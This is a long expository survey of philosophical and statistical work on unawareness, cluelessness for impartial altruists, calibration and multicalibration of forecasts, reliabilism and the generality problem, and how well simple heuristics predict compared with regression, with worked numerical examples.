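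Mahtani thinks that people often have an attitude to a possibility before it comes to mind. A first-time guest in a shared flat would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so something else must explain the difference, and on Mahtani's view it is the attitude each already had. If she is right, many cases that look like unawareness are closer to ordinary uncertainty. But she doesn't extend this to cases involving radically new concepts, which worry sceptics most.

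Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that people must revise their picture of the possibilities before they assign probabilities to them, and that Mahtani's examples show the need for a theory of that earlier stage. The guest has to see that the new tenant is one more person who might be singing, and the person with the coin has to see that Stonehenge is only another way of landing tails. Such revisions are much easier than the one nineteenth-century physicists faced when they first met Einstein's special theory of relativity, another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, because the theory changed how their ideas about light fitted together.

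### DiGiovanni's argument

These rules apply once a possibility has come to mind, but people have to act before that. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that this leaves some of them with no basis for choosing. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises it in three premises:

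1. To prefer action A to action B on these grounds, an altruist needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank A higher.
2. Someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

An impartial altruist therefore has no justification for preferring any action to any other.

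DiGiovanni uses "coarse" to mean that people can't conceive of some outcomes at all and can describe others only vaguely. For example, "humans settle other planets" covers both wonderful and terrible futures. Its value depends on how someone fills in the details, and the evidence allows many ways of doing so. DiGiovanni therefore represents the value of an action by a range of values, one for each plausible way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if it has a higher value under all of them.

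Suppose the foreseeable effects of a project are worth 10 points, and plausible views about everything else add anything from −50 to +60. The total then lies between −40 and +70. DiGiovanni means that the evidence doesn't support any single figure in this range, rather than that more thought would find the true one. Choosing 15 would therefore be as arbitrary as choosing −15. The altruist also isn't indifferent between the project and doing nothing, because an indifferent person would choose the project if it improved by one point. That improvement would only move the range to between −39 and +71, so the altruist still couldn't say which is better.

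DiGiovanni argues that intuition can't be relied on to narrow the range, because nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about the whole future are accurate, and they may depend on something other than the truth. For example, people may be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting. An intuition is then one more piece of evidence of unknown weight.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. This person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and probably wouldn't have thought of promoting science. DiGiovanni thinks people today have probably missed considerations that are just as important.

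### Why sandwiches are different

An argument like this could easily undermine everyday judgements too, since nobody can list all the consequences of eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni exempts such judgements because people understand how sandwiches affect the body and have a long record of eating them safely. If people care only about lunch, the plausible ways of filling in the missing details might give eating the sandwich a value between 9 and 11 points, and eating is the better choice under all of them. The exemption ends where the choice of details starts to change the verdict.

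The crew of Flight 1549 were on the safe side of this threshold. They had never landed that plane on the Hudson, but the geometry of gliding is well understood, and pilots use it on every approach. By contrast, the total effect of an action on the next million years is not well understood, and nobody has regular practice in predicting it.

DiGiovanni's conclusion also doesn't imply that nothing matters, because someone who can't compare total consequences can still care about honesty or the people around them.

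### Heuristics and best guesses

One reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen, is that altruists can compare actions by heuristics instead of by expected value. DiGiovanni answers that the fact that a heuristic favours an action is no reason to think the action better, unless there is some reason to think the heuristic tracks the action's consequences. In the ecological tradition, a rule can be reliable even if its user has no such reason, as with the Norway rats. But researchers can check the rats' rule by seeing which rats get poisoned, and nobody can check a rule for improving the distant future this way. Such a rule could therefore be reliable without anyone being able to tell.

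Other critics replied in 2026 that heuristics are acceptable because they serve a precise expected value, even if nobody works out the number. They think an altruist should act as if enough thought would produce one. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a judgement can have good grounds that nobody can yet state. These critics also doubt that unawareness, meaning what a person's model leaves out, is a smaller problem when choosing a sandwich than when thinking about the distant future, because no one can look outside their own model to compare what is missing.

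DiGiovanni again answers this kind of objection by appealing to the threshold, since mechanisms and track records give grounds for trusting beliefs about a sandwich but not beliefs about the distant future. The critics are right that extending any track record to a new case, even the next sandwich, goes beyond the evidence, but the gap is much smaller after billions of sandwiches. Forecasting political events a year or two ahead is an intermediate case, and the two sides disagree about how much forecasters' success there shows about the distant future.

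The same critics say that unknown effects should cancel out on average. Someone who doesn't know which of two hidden piles of objects is heavier can reasonably assign them the same expected weight. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering one unknown effect may also change what a person should expect of the rest, which breaks any symmetry.

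Both sides agree that an altruist has to do something. DiGiovanni argues that being forced to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for the choice. He sees basing choices on individual reasons, without adding them up, as a promising route to a better reply. On that approach, a known benefit might justify an action until somebody finds a comparable reason against it. The difficulty is explaining why the reasons people happen to have found should outweigh those they haven't.

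### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats the problem as a shortage of computation. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. They may still be surprised that a campaign against beef could increase the suffering of farm animals. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn that conclusion from the two facts.

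Let *v* be someone's present estimate of how much better one action is than another. West assumes that rational people can't predict which way further thought will move their estimate, because if they could, they would move it now. The future changes are then uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final estimate, *R*. If *v* is positive, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that unlimited thought would reverse the ranking:

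$$P(\text{reversal}) \le \frac{1}{1 + v^2/R}$$

With *v* = 3 and *R* = 1, the chance is at most 10%. With *v* = 10, it is at most about 1%. A person could therefore keep thinking until the limit was low enough and then act.

Stockfish, the leading chess program, does something similar. In West's example, its preferred move changed on the 16th round of search, so it kept searching. The move changed back on the 18th round and was still the same on the 20th, so the program stopped and played it.

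The inequality holds for any distribution of future changes, but using it requires an estimate of *R*. West proposes estimating *R* from the size of past changes, on the assumption that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. If the largest one is still to come, the estimate will be far too low. If *R* is really 100 instead of 1, the limit for *v* = 3 is 92%, which is not reassuring. In a related objection, Pedro Afonso commented on the essay that chess programs' rules of thumb are reliable because they were learned from huge numbers of similar games, and that the future may not resemble the past in the same way. West agreed that the estimate of *R* deserves some scepticism.

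West compares his assumption about changes of mind to the property that makes logical inductors hard to exploit. But no program can calculate, in general, when a logical inductor's prices will come close to their final values, so his stopping point depends on the extra assumption about the order of considerations.

West's limit also applies only within a person's own model. He imagines someone choosing between two research projects who sensibly ignores which one a friend called Bob finds cooler. If Bob becomes an influential politician five years later, his preference may turn out to have been the most important consideration. West accepts that his method can't protect against such cases. It deals with conclusions people could have drawn from what they knew, which covers the campaign against beef but not the continent Columbus found.

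### Inferring that something is missing

A person can't give an example of something they have never thought of, because giving the example brings it to mind. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, prove a formal counterpart. In the standard logics of belief and awareness, a person can't believe that there are propositions they are unaware of.

Grant and Quiggin argue that bounded reasoners can still find support for this conclusion by induction. They can remember times when something they hadn't considered happened. They can also notice that other people are unaware of things and infer that they probably are too. An aviation regulator could reason this way about emergency checklists. If Airbus had not considered a double engine failure at low altitude, manufacturers have probably overlooked other emergencies too, even though the regulator can't name one.

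This kind of reasoning can affect what people do. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret the precautionary principle as a heuristic for people who may face unpleasant surprises. The picnic host could choose a park with two roads leading to it, so that guests could still get there if a race, a fallen tree or a burst pipe closed one road, even if the host had thought of none of these. The heuristic is harder to apply when, as for DiGiovanni's altruist, every option could go wrong in unknown ways, because it may then be unclear which one is cautious.

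### Estimating the chance of something new

Sometimes a reasoner can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing. Suppose an airline has sorted 1,000 incident reports into kinds, and 30 of the reports are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 30/1,000, or 3%.

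To see why, imagine shuffling the reports and looking at the last one. It is new compared with the other 999 exactly when it is the only report of its kind, and this is true of 30 of the 1,000 reports that might have come last. More formally, let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the chance that a report is of kind *k*, and let *N*<sub>1</sub> be the number of kinds that appear exactly once in *n* reports. Then

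$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a report is of a kind absent from *n* − 1 others. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or what the missing ones might be. It is also fairly precise. If ten other kinds appeared exactly twice, its typical error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

The shuffling argument works only if the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones and the order doesn't matter. If the airline buys a new type of plane, the old reports may be a poor guide to how often that plane will fail in new ways. The estimate can also miss rare events. If a kind of accident has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each report, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 reports will include none. The 3% figure also doesn't distinguish trivial surprises from disastrous ones.

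The method doesn't solve the problem facing DiGiovanni's altruist. People find the obvious or interesting considerations first, so the ones discovered so far are not a random sample. If the most important ones come first, as West assumes, that would also make the sample unrepresentative. Even a sound estimate of how often new considerations appear would not show whether they favour an action or count against it.

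When a new kind of incident appears, the airline also has to adjust its other probabilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to such sampling, so the relative likelihoods of the kinds already seen stay the same. That seems reasonable for unrelated incidents, but a new kind of engine fault may show that some earlier reports had the same cause.

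### Why a sample can't show that the truth is on the list

A reasoner might instead ask whether its hypotheses include the true description of the environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) proves that no method can always answer this from a limited sample. For any sample size, there are environments in which every method does barely better than guessing.

A lottery machine with a trillion numbered tickets can illustrate the proof. A player has only one hypothesis, that every play of any ticket has a 50% chance of winning. The hypothesis is true if the machine tosses a fair coin at each play. But if its maker tossed a coin once for each ticket and fixed the result forever, the hypothesis is badly wrong, because every ticket either always wins or always loses.

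The player tries 1,000 tickets at random, and about half of them win. The chance that any ticket comes up twice is about one in two million, and without a repeat both machines produce the same pattern of results, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart. With only a million tickets, about 1,200 plays would give an even chance of a repeat, but for any sample size, a machine with enough tickets would make a repeat unlikely.

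The player could easily find out by playing one ticket several times. If the machine tosses a coin at each play, the chance of 11 identical results in a row is about one in 1,000. Jiang notes that the proof doesn't apply to learners that can return to the same situation in this way. A game-playing program can restart from a saved position, but a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

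Statisticians can still catch some false models by checking them against the data, but others may pass. A false model that passes need not predict badly. A player who gives every new ticket a 50% chance of winning is well calibrated with either machine, and nobody without inside information could do better until a ticket came up again.

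## Which measure of reliability matters

The lottery player can be well calibrated despite having false beliefs about how the machine works. Whether the player counts as reliable depends on the measure, and some of the dispute over heuristics is about which measure to use.

### Why a Bayesian must expect to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster who makes a forecast each day, and learns the result before making the next, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. Because they give "above" a 50% chance whatever has happened so far, the results should look to them like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum is above the named temperature on 80 of the next 100 days, they have to treat this as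 a fluke with a probability of less than one in a billion.

The theorem also covers checks on selected days, such as Mondays or days after rain, provided the checker decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. If the checker selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days in the selection will shrink to zero.

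A forecaster who sees that it has rained on only 20% of the days given a 30% chance could correct for this by saying 20% next time. Dawid points out that this correction is incoherent, because the forecaster already knew the record when choosing 30% and should have taken it into account then. Since forecasts are rarely well calibrated in practice, he found it hard to accept that a rational person must rule out miscalibration, and he wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities like the output of a computer program and change them when they fail. Gelman and Shalizi follow the same advice when they test a model from outside.

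In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that the theorem describes a forecaster who has decided in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including scientific discoveries that nobody has made. No human could list all these possible observations, so a bounded forecaster can't be coherent in the sense the theorem requires and has no reason to be certain of being calibrated.

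### How random forecasts defeat an adversary

The Bayesian's certainty can be misplaced. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* gives a simple version of the argument, which applies to any fixed forecasting method. An adversary who controls the weather makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are miscalibrated. Putnam used the same construction against computable priors.

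Belot also proves that failure is "typical" in a sense taken from topology. However well a forecaster has done so far, some continuation of the weather would ruin the record, and this could happen infinitely many times. That doesn't make failure probable, because this sense of "typical" involves no probabilities, and real weather isn't chosen to make forecasters fail.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence, without knowing anything about the weather. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the adversary in this game as seeing everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

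A forecaster can do this by choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts, a method that Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, trace to a 1999 paper by Foster. Suppose the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running error for each forecast, which is the number of rainy days on which they used it minus the number it implied. The error for 0% can never be negative, and the error for 100% can never be positive. So either some forecast has an error of zero, and the forecaster can use it, or there are two neighbours where the lower one has a positive error and the higher one has a negative error.

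Suppose it has rained on 6 more of the days forecast at 40% than that forecast implies, and on 3 fewer of the days forecast at 50%. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the two errors balance on average. Rain would increase the 40% error if the forecast is 40%, or reduce the 50% error if the forecast is 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The squares of the two errors add up to 45. On average, this total rises by 0.69 if it rains and by 0.62 if it doesn't, so the adversary gains almost nothing by choosing one over the other. If the forecaster had been certain to say 40%, rain would have raised the total by 7.56.

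A forecaster who does this every day keeps each running error small as a share of all days. In the long run, that share is no bigger than about the gap between neighbouring forecasts, and the forecaster can make the gap as small as they like by using a finer scale.

Belot notes that randomising doesn't help if the adversary sees the announced forecast before choosing the weather. Investors and voters are in that position when they react to published forecasts.

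### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

If someone who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated, then calibration is poor evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. They judge forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. The score splits into two parts:

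$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(c_s-a_s)^2}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(a_s-\bar a(c_s)\big)^2}_{\text{refinement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(c_s-\bar a(c_s)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Here *c<sub>s</sub>* is the forecast on day *s*, *a<sub>s</sub>* is the weather, and *ā*(*c<sub>s</sub>*) is the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast. The refinement term is small when days with the same forecast have the same weather.

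| Forecaster | Odd days | Even days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the pattern but hedges | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster who hedges is the only one of the three who is badly calibrated, yet anyone who listened for a week would learn how to tell from the forecast whether to carry one.

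Foster and Hart prove that calibration errors are easy to remove. Each day, the forecaster replaces their original forecast with the share of rainy days among the earlier days when they had made the same original forecast. Whatever the weather, this lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration error, apart from an amount that shrinks to zero over time, as long as the forecaster uses a limited number of different forecasts. The hedger's 75% would become 100% after its first use. Dawid had called this kind of correction incoherent and worried that nothing guaranteed it would help, but Foster and Hart's theorem provides that guarantee. The correction doesn't help the forecaster who always says 50%, however, because it rained on about half of those days.

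A Brier score still has to be judged against a baseline. In a town where it rains at random on half of all days, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.25, but the same score would be poor in a town where rain is easier to predict. Regret accounts for this by comparing a forecaster's score with the scores of other methods on the same days.

### Calibration on many groups at once

Dawid suggested a more demanding test of calibration, which also checks the forecasts on selected subsets of days. Suppose a Bayesian assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, and initially treats all values of that chance as equally likely. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, the forecast is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If rainy and dry days alternate, this approaches 50%, and the forecaster is calibrated despite having a false model. But the forecaster fails Dawid's test, because on days after rain the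 forecast is still about 50% and it never rains.

In 2018 the computer scientist Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed this kind of check into *multicalibration*. A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups, which may overlap, if events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time within every group, and likewise for every other forecast. For example, if a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of some disease and 100 of them fall ill, the model is calibrated overall. But if 400 of the patients smoke and 80 of those smokers fall ill, the risk is 20% for smokers and about 3% for everyone else, so the model fails the check when the list includes smokers.

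A list that includes odd and even days would also expose the forecaster who always says 50%, but a list of the seven days of the week would not. Because a week has an odd number of days, each day of the week is wet one week and dry the next, so a 50% forecast matches its average. Multicalibration therefore detects only the patterns that somebody thought to check, just as a Bayesian can learn only what is in the hypothesis space.

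Perdomo and Recht survey *defensive forecasting*, a family of methods that make no assumptions about the future and choose each forecast to correct past errors. These methods can satisfy several demands at once, such as a form of calibration together with low regret compared with a class of simple formulas. But useless forecasts can satisfy a weak demand. If the test is only that the average forecast should match the overall share of rainy days, the method reduces to predicting whatever happened yesterday. Over *T* days, the average forecast differs from the share of rainy days by at most 1/*T*. If rainy and dry days alternate, this method passes the test but is wrong every day.

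In another of their examples, a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature falls below it 90% of the time. The forecaster can meet this target without any weather data by naming an absurdly high figure on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht conclude that these guarantees are only as good as the standard someone chooses, and that no algorithm can ensure that the future will resemble the past.

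### Reliabilism and the generality problem

Philosophers face a similar choice of groups when they ask whether a single belief is justified. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Under this view, called *reliabilism*, people don't need to know that the process is reliable, so a pilot can be justified in trusting the windshield rule without knowing any aerodynamics. According to Dusi's *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality* (2024), reliabilists don't specify exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, but it presumably has to be well above half.

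In 1998 the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed what is now known as the *generality problem*. Suppose the football fan uses take-the-best and concludes that Rovers will win. The same reasoning can also be described as judging by home advantage, or as judging by home advantage in a cup match. Say these three processes are right 74%, 68% and 49% of the time. Whether the belief is justified then depends on which description the reliabilist uses, even though the fan reasoned only once. If the description is so narrow that it fits only this match, the process is right either always or never, and every true belief is justified.

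Multicalibration requires accuracy in every one of the overlapping groups, so there is no need to choose among them. A reliabilist who wants a yes-or-no verdict on one belief can't impose the same requirement, because nearly every process fails in some group.

Dusi wants a version of reliabilism that suits bounded reasoners. Goldman had counted ignoring relevant evidence as an unreliable process, which would rule out the take-the-best heuristic everywhere. On Dusi's version, a process is rational *in an environment* if it usually produces true beliefs there under normal conditions. Requiring normal conditions excludes processes that succeed only through freak help. For example, a man might read the temperature from a broken thermometer while a guardian angel secretly adjusts the heating to match it. His beliefs would all be true, but his method would fail in an ordinary room.

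Tying reliability to an environment is an improvement, since take-the-best does suit some environments better than others. But Dusi also says that take-the-best is irrational when later cues can outweigh an earlier one, because it then produces mostly false beliefs. That doesn't follow, because a rule can be less accurate than the alternatives and still be right most of the time. On the German cities task, even a random order of cues got 70% of the comparisons right. By Dusi's definition, a rule like that could count as rational even where a clearly better one is available. When discussing Gigerenzer's notion of ecological rationality, Dusi suggests a remedy, which is to require both a high share of true beliefs and better results than the alternative.

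The generality problem also returns, because someone has to say which environment the fan is in. It could be football, cup matches, or matches in which each cue outweighs all the later ones. Dusi lists some features that matter, such as the number of options and the amount of past data, but doesn't claim that the list is complete. When giving advice, it is reasonable to use the narrowest description that the person can recognise at the time. The fan can tell a cup match from a league match, so it makes sense to have a rule for each, but the fan usually can't tell whether each cue outweighs all the later ones. This won't satisfy a reliabilist who thinks that justification doesn't depend on what people can recognise.

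Dusi leaves another objection open. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he is one. Many philosophers think Norman's beliefs aren't justified, even though they come from a reliable process. The Norway rats that trust the smell of other rats' breath are in Norman's position. Few people would call a rat irrational for this, but someone who can ask whether a rule works seems to need a reason to trust it.

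### Heuristics as the best a limited person can do

*Reasoning with heuristics* (Karlan 2021) defends heuristics while keeping the traditional standard, by which an ideal reasoner weighs all the evidence correctly. A person with limited abilities can't do this, and has to choose between a heuristic and a clumsy attempt at the ideal method. Karlan cites evidence that the heuristic is often more accurate. He calls using it a "local rational maximum", meaning that any small change to the person's reasoning would make it worse, even though better ways of reasoning exist. An adviser who knew everything about the person's limits would tell them to use the heuristic.

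Doing one's best may only excuse a failure. Someone who can't tell gin from gasoline and serves a guest gasoline may have done as well as they could without achieving anything. Karlan thinks heuristics are different because they are also quite accurate in absolute terms, at least in everyday settings.

Karlan doesn't defend every heuristic equally. A person who has heard of Munich but not of Dortmund can correctly guess that Munich is larger. He considers this a good way to guess when there is nothing else to go on, but not a good way to form beliefs when one could look the answer up. He also accepts that heuristics are less robust than ideal rules, because they can fail when their environment changes, while a valid deduction from true premises gives a true conclusion in any environment.

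Thorstad proposes judging each level of deliberation separately, which supports a similar defence. Someone who accepts this proposal can defend a heuristic without defending every belief it produces.

### Coherence against accuracy

Tversky and Kahneman had judged the answers about Linda by coherence, and coherence has a defence in terms of accuracy itself. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 30% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. If they change both figures to 20%, their total squared error falls whatever the truth about Linda is:

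| The truth about Linda | Error with 10% and 30% | Error with 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| A feminist bank teller | 1.30 | 1.28 |

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower squared error in every possible case.

But coherent people aren't necessarily more accurate than incoherent ones. Kadane pointed out that someone who is certain it will rain on every odd day and on no even day is coherent. If it rained at random on half of all days, this person would have a Brier score of about 0.5, twice as bad as always saying 50%. Finding coherent beliefs that improve on incoherent ones also takes computation. This is easy in the Linda problem, but impossible in practice when connecting two beliefs requires a calculation as long as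 finding a remote digit of π.

In 2016, the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that incoherence harms people, for example by losing them money or damaging their health, and found very little. This gives only limited support to heuristics, because a harm that few researchers have measured can still be real. But the harm is plausibly small, since most people rarely meet anyone who offers the series of bets that would exploit their incoherence. The physicians who misjudged the mammogram problem were wrong by a factor of ten, but a perfectly coherent physician who started with the wrong figures could do just as much harm.

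### Choosing a measure by its use

Whether take-the-best is a reliable way for a fan to pick winners depends on the measure. A reliabilist will approve if the rule picks enough winners in this league. Someone who cares about regret will approve only if no available method does much better, so their verdict may change when somebody invents a new one. Someone who wants convergence to the truth will object that the fan's picks may never become as good as the data allow, however many matches the fan watches. Heuristics tend to look worst when judged by coherence.

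Calibration doesn't apply until the fan states a probability, because take-the-best only names a winner. The fan could state the validity of the cue that decided the prediction, such as 70% for home advantage. But the fan uses home advantage only when the league table doesn't separate the teams, and it may predict winners more or less accurately in those matches than in general. The rule could then pick winners well even though the fan's stated confidence was badly off.

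How someone uses a belief could settle which measure of reliability matters. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that people can use calibrated forecasts to predict how many events will happen, but not which ones. That is enough to predict their total gains and losses if the forecasts are calibrated separately on each set of events with the same stakes. When this holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total will actually earn more.

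A caterer works in the place where it rains on odd days. The caterer has a wedding every odd day and loses $1,000 if it rains, and has a small lunch every even day and loses $100 if it rains. Hiring a tent costs $600 and prevents the loss. With a forecast of 50% every day, the expected loss from rain at a wedding is $500, so the caterer never hires a tent. Over 100 days the caterer expects to lose $27,500 but loses $50,000, while a tent at every wedding would have kept the loss to $30,000. The forecasts were calibrated overall but not on the wedding days, which mattered most.

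The crew of Flight 1549 needed to know whether their plane would reach the runway, so their rule had to separate the glides that make it from the ones that fall short. A rule that was right only about the total over many glides would not have helped them. The most direct way to choose between two rules for the same job is to count how often each is right about cases that nobody used to build it.

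## Do simple rules predict as well as fuller models?

In 1999 the psychologists Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best and tallying on 20 data sets against multiple regression, a fuller model that estimates a weight for every cue, allows for overlap between cues, and adds up the weighted cues. They also tested Minimalist, a rule that works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order. Each task was a comparison, such as which of two houses sold for more or which of two mammals sleeps longer, based on between 3 and 18 cues. They fitted each method to half the objects in a data set and tested it on the other half.

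| Method | Cues looked up per comparison | Right on the objects used for fitting | Right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old cases best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new ones, while take-the-best's fell only four. Take-the-best was the most accurate method on new cases and used less than a third of the information that regression did, which made it hard to dismiss heuristics as inferior substitutes for proper calculation.

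But the contest put regression at a disadvantage. The house-price data covered only 22 houses, so regression had to estimate ten weights from 11 of them. The researchers also reduced every numerical cue to whether the object was above the median, so a house slightly larger than the median counted the same as a much larger one. This removed information about the size of differences, which regression can use but the heuristics can't.

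### Sixty-three data sets

Şimşek and Buckmann kept the full numbers when they tested predictions on their 63 data sets, most of them from earlier studies. They again trained each method on half the objects and tested it on the rest. Logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, got 74.7% of the new comparisons right. Decision trees, which sort cases by a learned series of questions, got 74.6%. Take-the-best got 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. The fuller models did better this time, but take-the-best made only about four more mistakes per thousand comparisons than logistic regression.

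A single cue did so well partly because numerical cues hardly ever tie. If the first cue is floor area, almost any two houses will differ on it, so take-the-best will rarely use the second cue.

Fitting past data more closely didn't improve predictions much either. The greedy method of ordering cues, which had come closest to the best possible order on past data, predicted better than ranking by validity in only four data sets. In 35 data sets, ranking by validity predicted better at some sample sizes and was never worse at the others.

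Şimşek and Buckmann also added training comparisons one at a time, never using the same object twice, to see how quickly each method learned. Tallying, which has the least to learn, generally did best when there were very few comparisons. The later parts of these learning curves come from fewer data sets, because only 34 were large enough for 20 training comparisons, and only 11 for 100.

A short calculation explains how a few examples can achieve so much. Suppose a cue, used correctly, gives the right answer a share *p* of the time, where *p* is more than half. The learner doesn't know which way it points, for example whether older houses sell for more or for less. One informative example, in which the two houses differ in both age and price, suggests the correct direction with probability *p*. The learner is then right about the next comparison with probability *p* if the direction is correct,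 and 1 − *p* if it isn't. The overall chance of being right is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The most the cue can ever achieve is *p*, and dividing by that gives

$$2p + \frac{1}{p} - 2$$

This ratio is lowest, at about 0.83, when *p* is 1/√2, or about 0.71. One example therefore gives the learner at least about 83% of the accuracy the cue can reach.

That figure overstates the benefit, because a guess is already right half the time. With a cue that is right 70% of the time, one example raises accuracy from 50% to 58%. That is 83% of the 70% the cue can achieve, but only 40% of the possible improvement over guessing. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, one example raises accuracy to 82%, which is 80% of the possible improvement. Learners therefore pick up strong cues faster than weak ones, but the weak ones also matter less.

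These results also answer the complaint that take-the-best takes too much work to set up. Critics had calculated that ranking the cues for the German cities task would take 30,627 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair of cities might take that many, but Şimşek and Buckmann's learners made most of their progress with a small sample.

### Heuristics as extremely strong priors

Neither contest included a regression with sensible prior assumptions about its weights. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) built a range of such models and proved that tallying and take-the-best lie at one end of that range.

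For tallying, they assumed that the learner already knows which way each cue points. The prior for each cue's weight is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a width of η. If η is large, the weights can follow the data almost freely, as in ordinary regression. If η is small, the learner is confident that every weight is close to zero, and needs a lot of evidence to change its mind. As η shrinks toward zero, so do all the weights, but they end up in equal proportions. Whatever the data were, the average value of each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* after seeing them satisfies

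$$\lim_{\eta \to 0}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w_i}{\eta}\right] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

when the cue is coded so that a positive weight is in the right direction. The choice between two teams depends only on which has the higher total, so tiny equal weights pick the same winner as large equal ones. The result is tallying, which learns nothing from the data about how much each cue is worth.

Take-the-best needed a different prior, one that plays down the overlap between cues. A team's league position and its recent goals both reflect how good the team is, and regression avoids counting the same strength twice. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the model ignores this overlap and weights each cue by its validity alone. Parpart and colleagues' proof therefore explains why take-the-best ignores the overlap, but not why it stops at one cue. They added the stopping as a separate decision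 rule, and with another decision rule the same model becomes tallying.

They then tested the whole range on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, using 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons where a data set had enough. In every data set, some prior of intermediate strength predicted better than the heuristic. When the learner knew in advance which way the cues pointed, even the regression end of the range predicted better than tallying. Regression predicted worse than heuristics only when it also had to learn the cues' directions, so much of its poor performance on small samples seems to come from getting those directions wrong.

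The amount of data also mattered. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training comparisons and lost to it with 100. But Parpart's team drew all these comparisons from the same 22 houses. With 100 training comparisons, each house appeared in about nine on average, so the test didn't measure how well either method would do on new houses.

These results are consistent with part of the "less is more" claim, that a simple rule can predict better than a standard fuller model when data are scarce. But Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) made a stronger claim in *Homo Heuristicus*, that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" even if thinking took no time or effort. That was false on the 20 data sets, because a model that used all the information but gave it reduced weight predicted better than the simple rules.

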